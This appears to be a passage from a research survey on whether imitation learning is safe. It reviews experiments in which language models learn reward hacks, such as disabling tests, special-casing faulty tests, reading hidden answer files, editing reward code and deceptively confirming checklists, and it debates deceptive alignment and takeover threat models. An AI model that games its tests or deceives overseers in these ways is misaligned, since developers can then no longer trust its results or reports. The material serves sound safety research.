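The demonstrations also seem to have shaped how the models cheated. Nearly all the hacks by Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the teacher's examples, disabled the test. All the hacks by Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned by reinforcement alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in size as well as in training. Khalifa and colleagues also report that hacking carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks, where the models copied expected answers from the visible tests. This differs from disabling a test, which suggests the models learned something broader than a memorized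 edit. However, the carryover appeared after reinforcement learning, so imitation alone may not produce it.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Removing every hack from the data may not stop a model from learning to hack if the examples include reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one incorrect test case, so a program could pass all the tests only by treating that case as an exception. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, it hacked 28% of the time.

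Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed remaining hacks with an automated judge and by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples, either with or without the original system prompt.

Training with the original prompt lowered the hack rate on new problems of the same kind. Training without the prompt raised the rate significantly above that of the untrained model, even though every answer in the data was honest. Training without the prompt also produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the original prompt. One reader of the post objected to this comparison, arguing that a prompt that asks for hacks teaches the model to hack on request rather than in general.

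The reasoning in the examples probably explains the increase. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers. In its reasoning, it considered adding a special condition to satisfy the faulty test, but it then wrote a program that just returned the minimum.

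Training on honest examples can increase hacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the system prompt the model considers an exception in 5% of its attempts and writes one in half of those, so it hacks 2.5% of the time. Training on the traces might raise the first figure to 30% and lower the second to 20%, and the model would then hack 6% of the time. A model that matched the data perfectly would often consider exceptions but never write one, so it would never hack on such problems. Hacking therefore increases only if training stops short of the optimum, which is likely with 146 examples. Another reader predicted that much longer training would eventually push the hack rate below its starting point.

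Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. This fits the arithmetic, because a model that already considers exceptions most of the time has less to learn from the traces and more from the honest endings. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

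The automated judge missed two or three hacks, which Azarbal and colleagues removed by hand. Such errors are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had first seen it in a multiple-choice version of the task that needed no judge. They did not train on the answers alone, which would have shown directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why the leading models hack today.

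Azarbal later used the same mechanism to reduce misbehaviour, in a method she calls recontextualization. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that allows it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader of those traces could at least see the interest in test cases, but in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. For example, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The copy then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

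This effect is possible because many settings of the weights fit the number lists about equally well but can lead the model to answer a question about animals differently.

When teacher and student start from the same weights, there is a reason to expect some transfer. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + δ the teacher's, with δ small. To a first approximation, one step of log-loss training on the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

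Δθ = ηFδ,

where η is the step size and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's probabilities on the training prompts. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is δ·Δθ = η δ·Fδ, which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the training prompts are about. If the two models start from different weights, δ is large and the approximation fails. Azarbal and colleagues relied on this condition when they tried other base models. They reasoned that a mostly subliminal effect would not carry over to them, and the gap between training with and without the system prompt did carry over.

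The argument does not show that the student acquires any particular trait. It also applies less directly to the cat experiment, where teacher and student have the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

The effect is fragile in models whose training outsiders can inspect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and a small Gemma model, with 10,000 number lists per dataset. LoRA saves computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. Its *rank* limits how complicated the correction can be. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. It was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

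The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with a rank-32 LoRA on number lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt, which names it as Qwen, and in 12.9% with an empty prompt. In tests with cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect, and turning it off only there removed nearly all of it.

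These results do not settle the question for all models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish its training method. Nief and colleagues also tested mostly favourite animals as traits. Whether a tendency to hack can pass through data as bare as number lists is a separate question.

### Hacks found from the reward in the prompt

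In early work on hacking in context, two 2024 papers by different researchers named Pan showed that feedback in the prompt can lead a language model to exploit that feedback. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) tested whether models would find a hack by reflecting on a low reward. In one of its tasks, a user asks the model to confirm that every item on a checklist is complete. Some are not, and the model can earn the reward only by making them look complete. After each failed attempt, the model sees its reward, reflects on how to do better, and tries again with its earlier attempts, rewards and reflections still in its input.

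GPT-4o-mini found the deception in 2% of runs with reflection and in none of 10,000 independent attempts without it. Repeated tries cannot explain that difference, because the true success rate without reflection is probably below 0.03%, which would give ten independent attempts less than a 0.3% chance of success. Three more capable models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, found the deception more often, in up to 97% of runs. In the most extreme task, where the model could edit the code that computed its reward, reflection alone never led to a hack.

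The model could not score well on the tasks honestly, and the prompt pressed it to score higher. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can find a hack under pressure more than whether it prefers hacking to solving the tasks honestly.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the successful attempts, one task after another. In two of three runs, the trained model edited its own reward code in a few cases, without any reflection at test time. It never did so after training on successes from single attempts. That comparison is weak, because only one of the single-attempt runs completed the sequence of tasks. The others produced too few successes to train on. The data contained only the attempt that worked, without the failures and reflections before it, so the model was copying hacks rather than learning how to find them.

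More recent models also find hacks as their experience accumulates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted hacks in it that a program could detect. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping the record of earlier games, while a hidden file held the solution. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always read it again in later games. Two other models never read it.

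Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the same pattern would appear if some runs were more prone to hacking from the start. Inserting a hack into the record of an honest run, or deleting one from a dishonest run, would show whether earlier hacks cause later ones. If they do, the model may only be repeating what worked, as Marks suggested for algorithm distillation. Kwon, Koh and colleagues found that a language model strongly copies its earlier attempts even when the rewards are wrong.

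Instructions forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate in every model Roth and colleagues tested but did not bring it to zero. Across all their games, twelve models hacked in 17% of runs on average, and a model that hacked often in one kind of game did not necessarily hack often in another.

Wrong feedback can also mislead a model that learned from a sound reward. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems and let them revise their programs over several rounds, showing them one failed public test each time. In an altered version, they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so a correct program would fail both. Hidden tests, which stayed correct, determined the score. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lower after revising than before. On the unaltered problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved with each round.

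It is debatable whether this is reward hacking. Most models rarely wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often they reinterpreted the problem so that the faulty test made sense, as a person who trusted the test might. Chen and colleagues count it as hacking because the model abandons a correct program to satisfy the feedback.

Further training made the problem worse. Chen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on the hidden tests, and the number of hacking steps rose from 61 to 196 in one model and from 229 to 855 in the other. The reward and the feedback during training were both sound, so the models had no reason to learn to doubt feedback. When Chen and colleagues added training examples with faulty feedback, the numbers fell to 119 and 85. These are counts, not rates, from an automated judge that agreed with the researchers on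 47 of 50 examples. The second model also did slightly worse on a separate set of new problems, perhaps because it became too reluctant to act on feedback.

### Imitating a learner whose reward is flawed

None of these experiments trains a model on whole learning histories produced under a flawed reward, the case where the problem would affect algorithm distillation most directly. A Dark Room with two hidden squares could test this. One square would be the intended goal and give a reward of 1 per step, and the other would be a fault that gives 2. Source agents that learn well would often find the goal first and then abandon it for the fault. Training on their histories would push a model to learn the same sequence, since predicting the switch lowers log loss as much as predicting the earlier improvement does.

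Such an experiment would record both the stated and the intended return in each test episode. If the imitator matches its source, both curves should follow the source's, including the fall in the intended return when the agents switch to exploiting the flaw. The experiment could then test the imitator with the faulty square in a familiar place, in a new place, or removed. An imitator that goes to the familiar place even when there is no reward there has copied a particular hack. An imitator that finds the fault wherever it is has learned to follow the stated reward. One that reaches the goal and keeps searching for something better has learned the source's tendency to keep exploring. A final test could introduce a different kind of fault, such as a square that gives reward each time the agent steps off it and back on.

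Two controls would help to identify the cause. One model would train only on the final behaviour of the same agents, without the learning that led to it. Another would train on complete histories in which the researchers had replaced the stated rewards with the intended ones. In those histories, agents would leave a rewarded square for an unrewarded one, so the second model might learn to make the same move even though the rewards don't explain it.

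### Keeping a cost low while reward rises

Research on *safe in-context reinforcement learning* studies a simpler version of the problem, where designers can measure what they want to avoid. At each step, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has a limit on its total cost per episode. One method, Safe AD, applies algorithm distillation to the histories of agents that were learning to earn reward while limiting cost. At test time, the user gives the distilled model a target for reward and a target for cost.

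Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared Safe AD with several alternatives. They report that Safe AD and the other baselines either failed to reduce cost consistently or gave up too much reward. Their own method starts from SCARED, an agent trained directly on reward with a penalty for cost, and adds a filter between the agent and its actions. The filter estimates the future cost Q(a) of each possible action a and compares it with the budget B that remains. It then multiplies the agent's probability for the action by

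exp(−max(0, Q(a) − B))

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the agent has a budget of 3 left and gives probability 60% to an action with an estimated cost of 5, and 40% to one with an estimated cost of 2. The first exceeds the budget by 2, so the filter multiplies its probability by e⁻², or about 0.14. After rescaling, the agent takes the expensive action 17% of the time and the cheap one 83%. The weights of the network stay fixed, but the estimates change as the record grows.

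Kwon, Moeini and colleagues tested the filter in five environments, where the agent had to learn from experience what was costly. In three of them, goals and obstacles were also near the centre in training but near the edges in testing.

| Environment | Return without filter | Return with filter | Cost without filter | Cost with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room with obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
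| Simulated four-legged body (Ant) | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Simulated running body (HalfCheetah) | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the other two environments, where the agent steers a simulated vehicle or point to a hidden goal, the filter raised cost in the first episodes and lowered it from the second or third. The agent cannot see the obstacles there, so it has to run into some of them to learn where they are. In HalfCheetah, the filter's predictions were least accurate, which may have made it too cautious. Across different budgets, the filter mostly kept the average cost within the limit, except when the budget was close to zero.

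Kwon, Moeini and colleagues prove a bound on how much of the safety margin an action can use up in one step. The bound depends on the errors in the learned cost estimates and does not guarantee that a whole run stays safe. The filter also needs a cost signal that covers the unwanted behaviour. In Countdown-Code, the difference between the proxy and true rewards would be such a signal, but researchers can compute it only because checking arithmetic is easy. A hack nobody has thought to measure adds nothing to the cost, so the filter would let it through.

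## Is imitation moderate only when the imitated process is moderate?

A student can copy a teacher's reward hacks even though its own loss contains no reward, so the safety of imitation seems to depend on what the model imitates. One possible rule is that matching a distribution is moderate only when the process that produced the data is moderate. Whether this is true depends on whether "moderate" describes the loss, the outputs, or the system that produces the outputs.

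### Three meanings of "moderate"

A *moderate loss* does not reward a model for exceeding the data. Log loss has this property whatever the data contain, as the example of the three replies showed.

*Moderate outputs* stay within the demonstrator's usual range, so the same model's outputs can be moderate relative to one demonstrator and extreme relative to another. For example, the transformer that learned Stockfish's evaluations is weaker than Stockfish but far stronger than most Lichess players.

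A *non-optimizing system* does not itself search for or learn actions that score well on some objective. It is the opposite of a learned optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one. A table listing the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without optimizing, while a beginner who thinks hard about every move optimizes but plays badly.

Whether algorithm distillation is moderate depends on which of the three meanings is used. Its loss is moderate. Its outputs are better than the average of the training histories but roughly as good as their final episodes. The method aims to produce a system that raises its own reward, so if it fully succeeds, the result is an optimizing system.

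### The reassuring argument

The case for expecting moderate outputs from an imitator has four steps:

1. Log loss is lowest when the model gives every output the same probability as the data do.
2. Training brings the model close to this minimum.
3. The model is therefore no more extreme than the process that produced its data.
4. That process is moderate.

If all of this holds, the model's outputs are moderate, but the system that produces them may not be, because a perfect copy of a cautious human planner would still plan.

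The theorem about the minimum covers only pure log loss on the data as the researchers prepared them. Weighting the examples by reward, or keeping only successful attempts, changes the distribution that the model matches. Most language models that people use have also had further training with rewards. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". For such a system, the four steps apply at most to the base policy.

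### What a low loss certifies

Training can come close to the minimum loss on average and still allow some rare, extreme behaviour, and the KL divergence determines how much.

Let P(y) be the probability that the source produces a whole episode y, let Q(y) be the imitator's probability for the same episode, and suppose the source never does some act X. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

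−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [Q(y) / P(y)] ≤ ln Σ Q(y),

where both sums run over the episodes that the source can produce. None of those episodes contains X, so the imitator's total probability for them is at most 1 − Q(X). Rearranging gives

Q(X) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL).

Suppose the source never does X and the imitator's divergence from it is 0.02 nats per episode (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). The imitator then has at most a 1.98% chance of doing X in an episode, which allows about 19,800 such episodes in a million. This bound is the tightest possible without further information, because an imitator that does X in 1.98% of its episodes and copies the source exactly in the rest has a divergence of 0.02 nats.

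The bound gives a real guarantee. It covers whole episodes, so it takes account of the imitator's own mistakes and where they lead, provided that the tasks and the environment are the same as in the data. But the divergence of an episode is the sum of the divergences at its steps, averaged over the source's behaviour, and small errors add up. For episodes of 1,000 steps:

| Excess loss per step | Divergence per episode | Episodes with X in a million, at most |
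|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 19,800 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 632,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 999,955 |

A model with an excess loss of 0.01 per step would look like an excellent fit, but its loss alone would guarantee almost nothing about X. The bound is also slightly looser if the source occasionally does X. If the source does X in 0.1% of episodes, a divergence of 0.02 is compatible with an imitator that does X in 2.4% of episodes.

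More demonstrations bring an imitator closer to the expert, but slowly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounds the divergence between the two over whole episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how closely the candidate policies can represent the expert, the bound is proportional to the length of the episode and inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. If the true divergence scales the same way, reducing it from 0.02 nats to a millionth of a nat takes about 20,000 times as many demonstrations.

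Developers can't determine the divergence from their training curves either, because they have only estimates of the data's entropy. Even if they knew the entropy exactly, they would have to average the loss over many episodes, because it varies from one to the next. If its standard deviation is 10 nats, they would need 250,000 episodes to bring the standard error down to 0.02 nats.

These are worst cases. An imitator's excess loss probably comes mostly from thousands of harmless errors, such as a slightly wrong probability for a synonym, and very little of it from X. The loss alone can't distinguish these errors from X, so evidence that an imitator avoids X has to come from elsewhere, such as running the imitator and checking for X. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, an experimenter needs about three million episodes without X.

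An imitator that does X in 1.98% of its episodes, though the source it imitates never does X, becomes more dangerous when developers train it further on reward. Suppose X earns a high score, and the penalty measures the new model's divergence from the imitator. The penalty for doing X in every episode is then ln(1/0.0198), or 3.9 nats, which a high enough reward outweighs. If the penalty measured divergence from the source itself, it would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an agent and the source can both be arbitrarily close to the same imitator while the agent's divergence from the source is infinite. Imitation learning makes KL(source‖imitator) small, but that doesn't guarantee a small KL(agent‖source), which safety after reward training requires.

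### Prompts that select the extreme part of the data

As in the earlier example of strong and weak agents, the input determines which part of a mixed dataset the model imitates. Suppose engines played 0.1% of the chess games in a dataset, and an engine's game reaches some very high standard 500 times as often as a person's. After reading part of such a game, a perfect predictor gives the hypothesis that an engine played it a probability of

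(0.001 × 500) / (0.001 × 500 + 0.999) = 0.33.

If engines reach the requested standard 5,000 times as often as humans do, the probability that a game at that standard is an engine's is 0.83. The model then plays mostly as an engine would, though the typical game in its data is a human one. Asking for exceptional output in effect selects the most optimized part of the mixture. So a model that matches the distribution perfectly can be moderate on average but not after a particular prompt.

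The fit may also be worse after an unusual prompt, because the divergence of 0.02 nats is an average over all episodes. If one episode in a thousand begins with a certain kind of prompt, and the model is perfect on the rest, the divergence after that kind of prompt can be as high as 20 nats, which is large enough to allow nearly any behavior.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider very capable language models, which they treat as predictors of whatever the data collection would have recorded. They treat a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world produced it. They expect pure predictors not to seize resources in order to predict better, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that", and this exception is their main worry.

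Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues use chess to explain how a model that predicts text might imitate an AI system instead of a person. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by an exceptional human, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a program. Similarly, if a user asks for a complete solution to a hard research problem that no person is likely to solve soon, the model may infer that an AI system wrote the solution. If it also gives some probability to AI systems that would publish such a text to manipulate readers, it may predict what one of those systems would write. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no dangerous system appears in the training data, because the model only needs to understand that such systems could exist, as people already do.

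They propose to fix this by asking only for what humans might plausibly have produced in circumstances without powerful AI. Otherwise, they note, the method works only if the future was going to be safe anyway, because a model that predicts a dangerous future will predict dangerous systems.

The experimental support is limited. After GPT-3.5 had written an article on the future of AI, it completed the sentence "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When the sentence came at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had tuned the model on reward, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They also got different outputs when they repeated the test later.

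It is also unclear how dangerous such a prediction would be. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitating humans against six arguments that it could lead to extinction. One is that a model might continue a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They reply that a human author can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work, so neither can an accurate imitation of that author. This is a good answer for a model that predicts a novelist, but a weaker one for a model that predicts the AI system itself. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare that case to a human who tries hard to act as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice it would be unwise to trust even though the imitation would be imperfect.

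### Situations the source never met

Log loss does not constrain a model's predictions for inputs outside the data. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting what it will do there requires a theory of how it generalizes. The usual theory assumes that the model favours simplicity, meaning the shorter explanations among those that fit the data.

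Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal learner of this kind, which represents every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour as a program and gives a program of n bits a starting weight proportional to 2^−n. Any of these programs can be altered by adding an instruction to pursue nearly the maximum reward after some event E. If E has never happened, the altered program has made the same predictions as the original, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the original. That relative weight is at least about 2^−Δ, where Δ is the number of bits the instruction takes. A learner that has never seen E therefore assigns some probability to the demonstrator becoming a reward maximizer after E, even if no human in its data ever behaved like one.

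Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction takes 1,000 bits. An imitator acting alone would follow it after E with a negligible probability of about 2^−1000. But that probability is high enough to matter for an agent trained on reward with a penalty for diverging from the imitator. The agent can adopt the policy of following the instruction for a total penalty of about 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, which averages 0.0007 nats per step over a lifetime of a million steps. So the theorem mainly shows a risk in using an imitator to restrain a reward maximizer, and it does little to undermine the safety of an imitator on its own.

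More training data barely helps. Adding data only removes the events it contains from those that have yet to happen, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that are missing from earlier recordings.

The theorem is about an ideal learner, and real networks only roughly favour short programs, if they do at all. To check whether it is relevant to real networks, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune an agent, with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They report that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this, with bad but "not catastrophic" results. They add that the experiment does not test their claim that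 near-optimal policies are simple. The theorem is alarming only if that claim is true.

An imitator could also ask for help instead of guessing. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes one that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and consults the demonstrator with the probability left over. If it believes the demonstrator goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, it might go left 50% of the time, go right 35%, and ask in the remaining 15%. The requests for help quickly become rarer. Unlike ordinary log loss, this method guarantees an upper limit on the imitator's probability of causing any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, even in an environment that never resets. Cohen and colleagues recommend such an imitator as the base policy, but they say that the exact method takes too much computation and that they lack the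 tools to test an approximation.

### Recovering a planner without its limits

In 2019, the machine learning researcher David Krueger made an argument that also relies on simplicity. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something like their planning process, though not an exact copy. People plan over limited periods and for limited ends, and a planner without those limits may be simpler to represent. The imitator could therefore learn an unbounded planner, which would pursue a goal much further than any person would.

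An imitator can go further than a moderate source would, even when its loss is at the minimum. Suppose a demonstrator in a 9×9 room walks to a visible reward if it is within ten steps and ignores it otherwise. The demonstrator always starts at the centre, and no square is more than eight steps from there, so the limit never affects the records. "Walk to the reward" and "walk to the reward if it is within ten steps" then have the same log loss, and the first rule is shorter. In a larger room, an imitator that had learned the shorter rule would walk 50 steps to a reward that the demonstrator would have ignored.

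Cohen and Hutter think this argument fails for human data. People get bored, take breaks and settle for good enough, so their actions contain plenty of evidence of their limits. A single record in which the demonstrator ignores a reward 12 steps away would rule out the unlimited rule in the example. A model might still copy humans in most contexts and plan optimally in a few where the recorded actions happened to be optimal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this would be a cumbersome description of the whole dataset. They also object that the argument uses "competence" in two senses. Careful human work looks like competent planning in the everyday sense, but it looks nothing like planning that first takes control of the world to be sure of success, which no human has ever done.

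They seem right about broad datasets in which people visibly stop, compromise and give up. The argument remains stronger for narrow datasets, such as records of agents in one type of room, where those limits may never appear. Krueger has also raised the concern that a neural network may discover planning first, as a general explanation of much of its data, and learn the human restrictions only later, planning without them in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to an advanced imitator that has fitted its data well, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous stage earlier in training, although a network at that stage may not be capable enough to do harm.

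Another objection targets Cohen and Hutter's basic argument, which is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be a very poor imitation. In a discussion of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with such power. The commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but because they will not be that powerful, which is less comforting than if they were safe because they had human motives. Another participant answered that most people have little desire for extreme power, that people gain power gradually, and that many imitators would exist and restrain each other. The commenter doubted that most people have so little desire for power, and would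 be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could.

The commenter's point is the gap in log loss again, because the data contain no inputs where the actor has total power. Cohen and Hutter describe a takeover as easy to distinguish from human behaviour, but training can only correct differences that show up on the training inputs. Some protection remains because an imitator that starts without power has to pass through ordinary situations to get it, such as finding a password or being offered more access than it needs. The data contain many people in those situations, so the bound on X applies there, but it stops applying if someone gives the imitator power directly.

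### Optimization upstream and downstream of imitation

Alignment researchers debating these arguments online have distinguished two ways an imitator can contain an optimizer. Optimization is *downstream* of imitation when a model optimizes because it is imitating something that does. For example, a language model might write out a search for the solution to a puzzle, as people and search programs do in its training data. Optimization is *upstream* when the model imitates because it is optimizing, either for accurate prediction or for some other goal that accurate imitation happens to serve.

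The rule about moderate sources makes sense only for downstream optimization, where the goal and its limits come from the source. An upstream optimizer could copy a very moderate source perfectly during training and still have entirely different limits. Its loss would match a plain imitator's, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

One argument for the downstream picture is that it was much easier to get optimization from the language models of 2022 by having them imitate a person solving a problem than by writing a text they could predict only by solving the problem. But some researchers expect that a strong enough predictor will search through possible human strategies for the one that best predicts a person's next move, because such a search is simpler to represent than a full account of why people think as they do. Nobody in the debate named a measurable point at which this search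 would begin.

Cohen and Hutter consider two arguments that involve upstream optimization. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, starts from the idea that good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about. Whatever makes these choices would aim at accurate prediction, and it might conclude that taking control of the world's computers would help. They reply that the choices have only ever affected a computation inside the model, so the simplest theory of their effects is that they affect nothing else. Something that holds this theory has no reason to plan for the outside world.

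The other argument concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which an optimizer inside the model imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a model would still need a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the optimizer's only useful function would be to approve that part's answer every time. A constant could do the same, so training should remove the optimizer or use its parameters for something more useful.

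The reply is plausible for a model with separate imitating and approving parts. It is less clear for a network that uses the same parameters for both, since gradually removing the optimizer might also damage the imitation. Neither side has experimental evidence, and both rely on intuitions about which computations are simpler.

On downstream optimization, Cohen and Hutter respond to a 2023 argument that they also trace to Yudkowsky. The argument is that an imitator of people who reason from ends to means must be able to reason this way itself, and might then conclude that the best means is to control humans. They reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan without carrying it out. An imitator could use such a routine, without sending any emails, to predict how someone would try to build a computer factory. This distinction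 offers less protection when an agent's outputs are connected to real tools. If the imitated person would send an email at this point, an accurate imitator sends it too, and the remaining protection is that the person's plans are of human quality and scope.

### Sources that are not moderate

Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns imitating humans, but humans vary. Another commenter on their paper listed groups whose members have called for human extinction or mass death, and asked what would happen if a model imitated them. The reply was that such groups can't afford to train the leading models, which imitate people in general. But these models can still imitate a small group when a prompt points to it, as in the chess example, so it also matters who writes the prompts.

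Developers now also deliberately train models on the outputs of systems optimized for reward, as DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025 and Khalifa, Khan and colleagues did with o4-mini in 2026. In these cases, the imitated system has already gone through the reward optimization that imitation was supposed to avoid.

Strictly filtering a moderate teacher's attempts for success also produces a less moderate source to imitate than the teacher alone.

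Some optimized output also enters training data by accident. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues predicted in 2023 that AI systems would write a growing share of the text developers collect from the internet. They expected this to make a predictor more likely, before considering a text's content, to attribute it to an AI system. The deliberate cases are better documented, and they are enough to show that it is no longer safe to assume by default that the imitated process is moderate.

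### Testing the rule in both directions

If the rule were exactly right, a moderate source would always give a moderate imitator and an extreme source would always give an extreme one.

An imitator of a moderate source usually produces moderate outputs on familiar inputs, up to the slack in the KL bound. It can produce extreme outputs if the data never show the source's limits, as in the small room, or if the prompt selects an extreme minority. The same can happen if someone adds optimization afterwards, by training the imitator on reward or by keeping the best-scoring of many samples.

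Expert distillation is a counterexample to any simple version of the rule that imitation is moderate only when the imitated process is moderate. Its sources were highly optimized, but the imitators did not improve in a new Dark Room. The sources in algorithm distillation were on average much further from the optimum, yet their imitators did improve.

Training optimized the experts by changing their weights, and the records of their final behavior contain only the result. An imitator is therefore more likely to optimize if the recorded actions respond to evidence about what scores well. The source's own score is a poor guide to whether its imitator will optimize.

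The earlier experiments fit this:

| Source | Imitator's outputs | Does the imitator optimize? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished experts in the Dark Room | poor on new goals | no |
| Agents still learning in the Dark Room | near the source's final level | it improves with experience, by a disputed method |
| Stockfish's evaluations of chess moves | very strong, but weaker than Stockfish | it runs no search program while it plays |
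| Twelve simple search programs for Countdown | slightly worse than the programs' average | yes, it writes out a search |

Imitating the best players in the table produced a model without an explicit search, while imitating twelve much weaker programs produced one that searches. The chess entry is uncertain, though, because a network may do something like a search internally.

An imitator that doesn't optimize can still produce extreme outputs. If the experts in a Dark Room had learned to exploit a faulty square that was always in the same place, the expert-distilled model would walk straight to it. The model would have moderate loss, its outputs would be within the experts' usual range, and it would not search, but it would still behave in a way the designers did not want.
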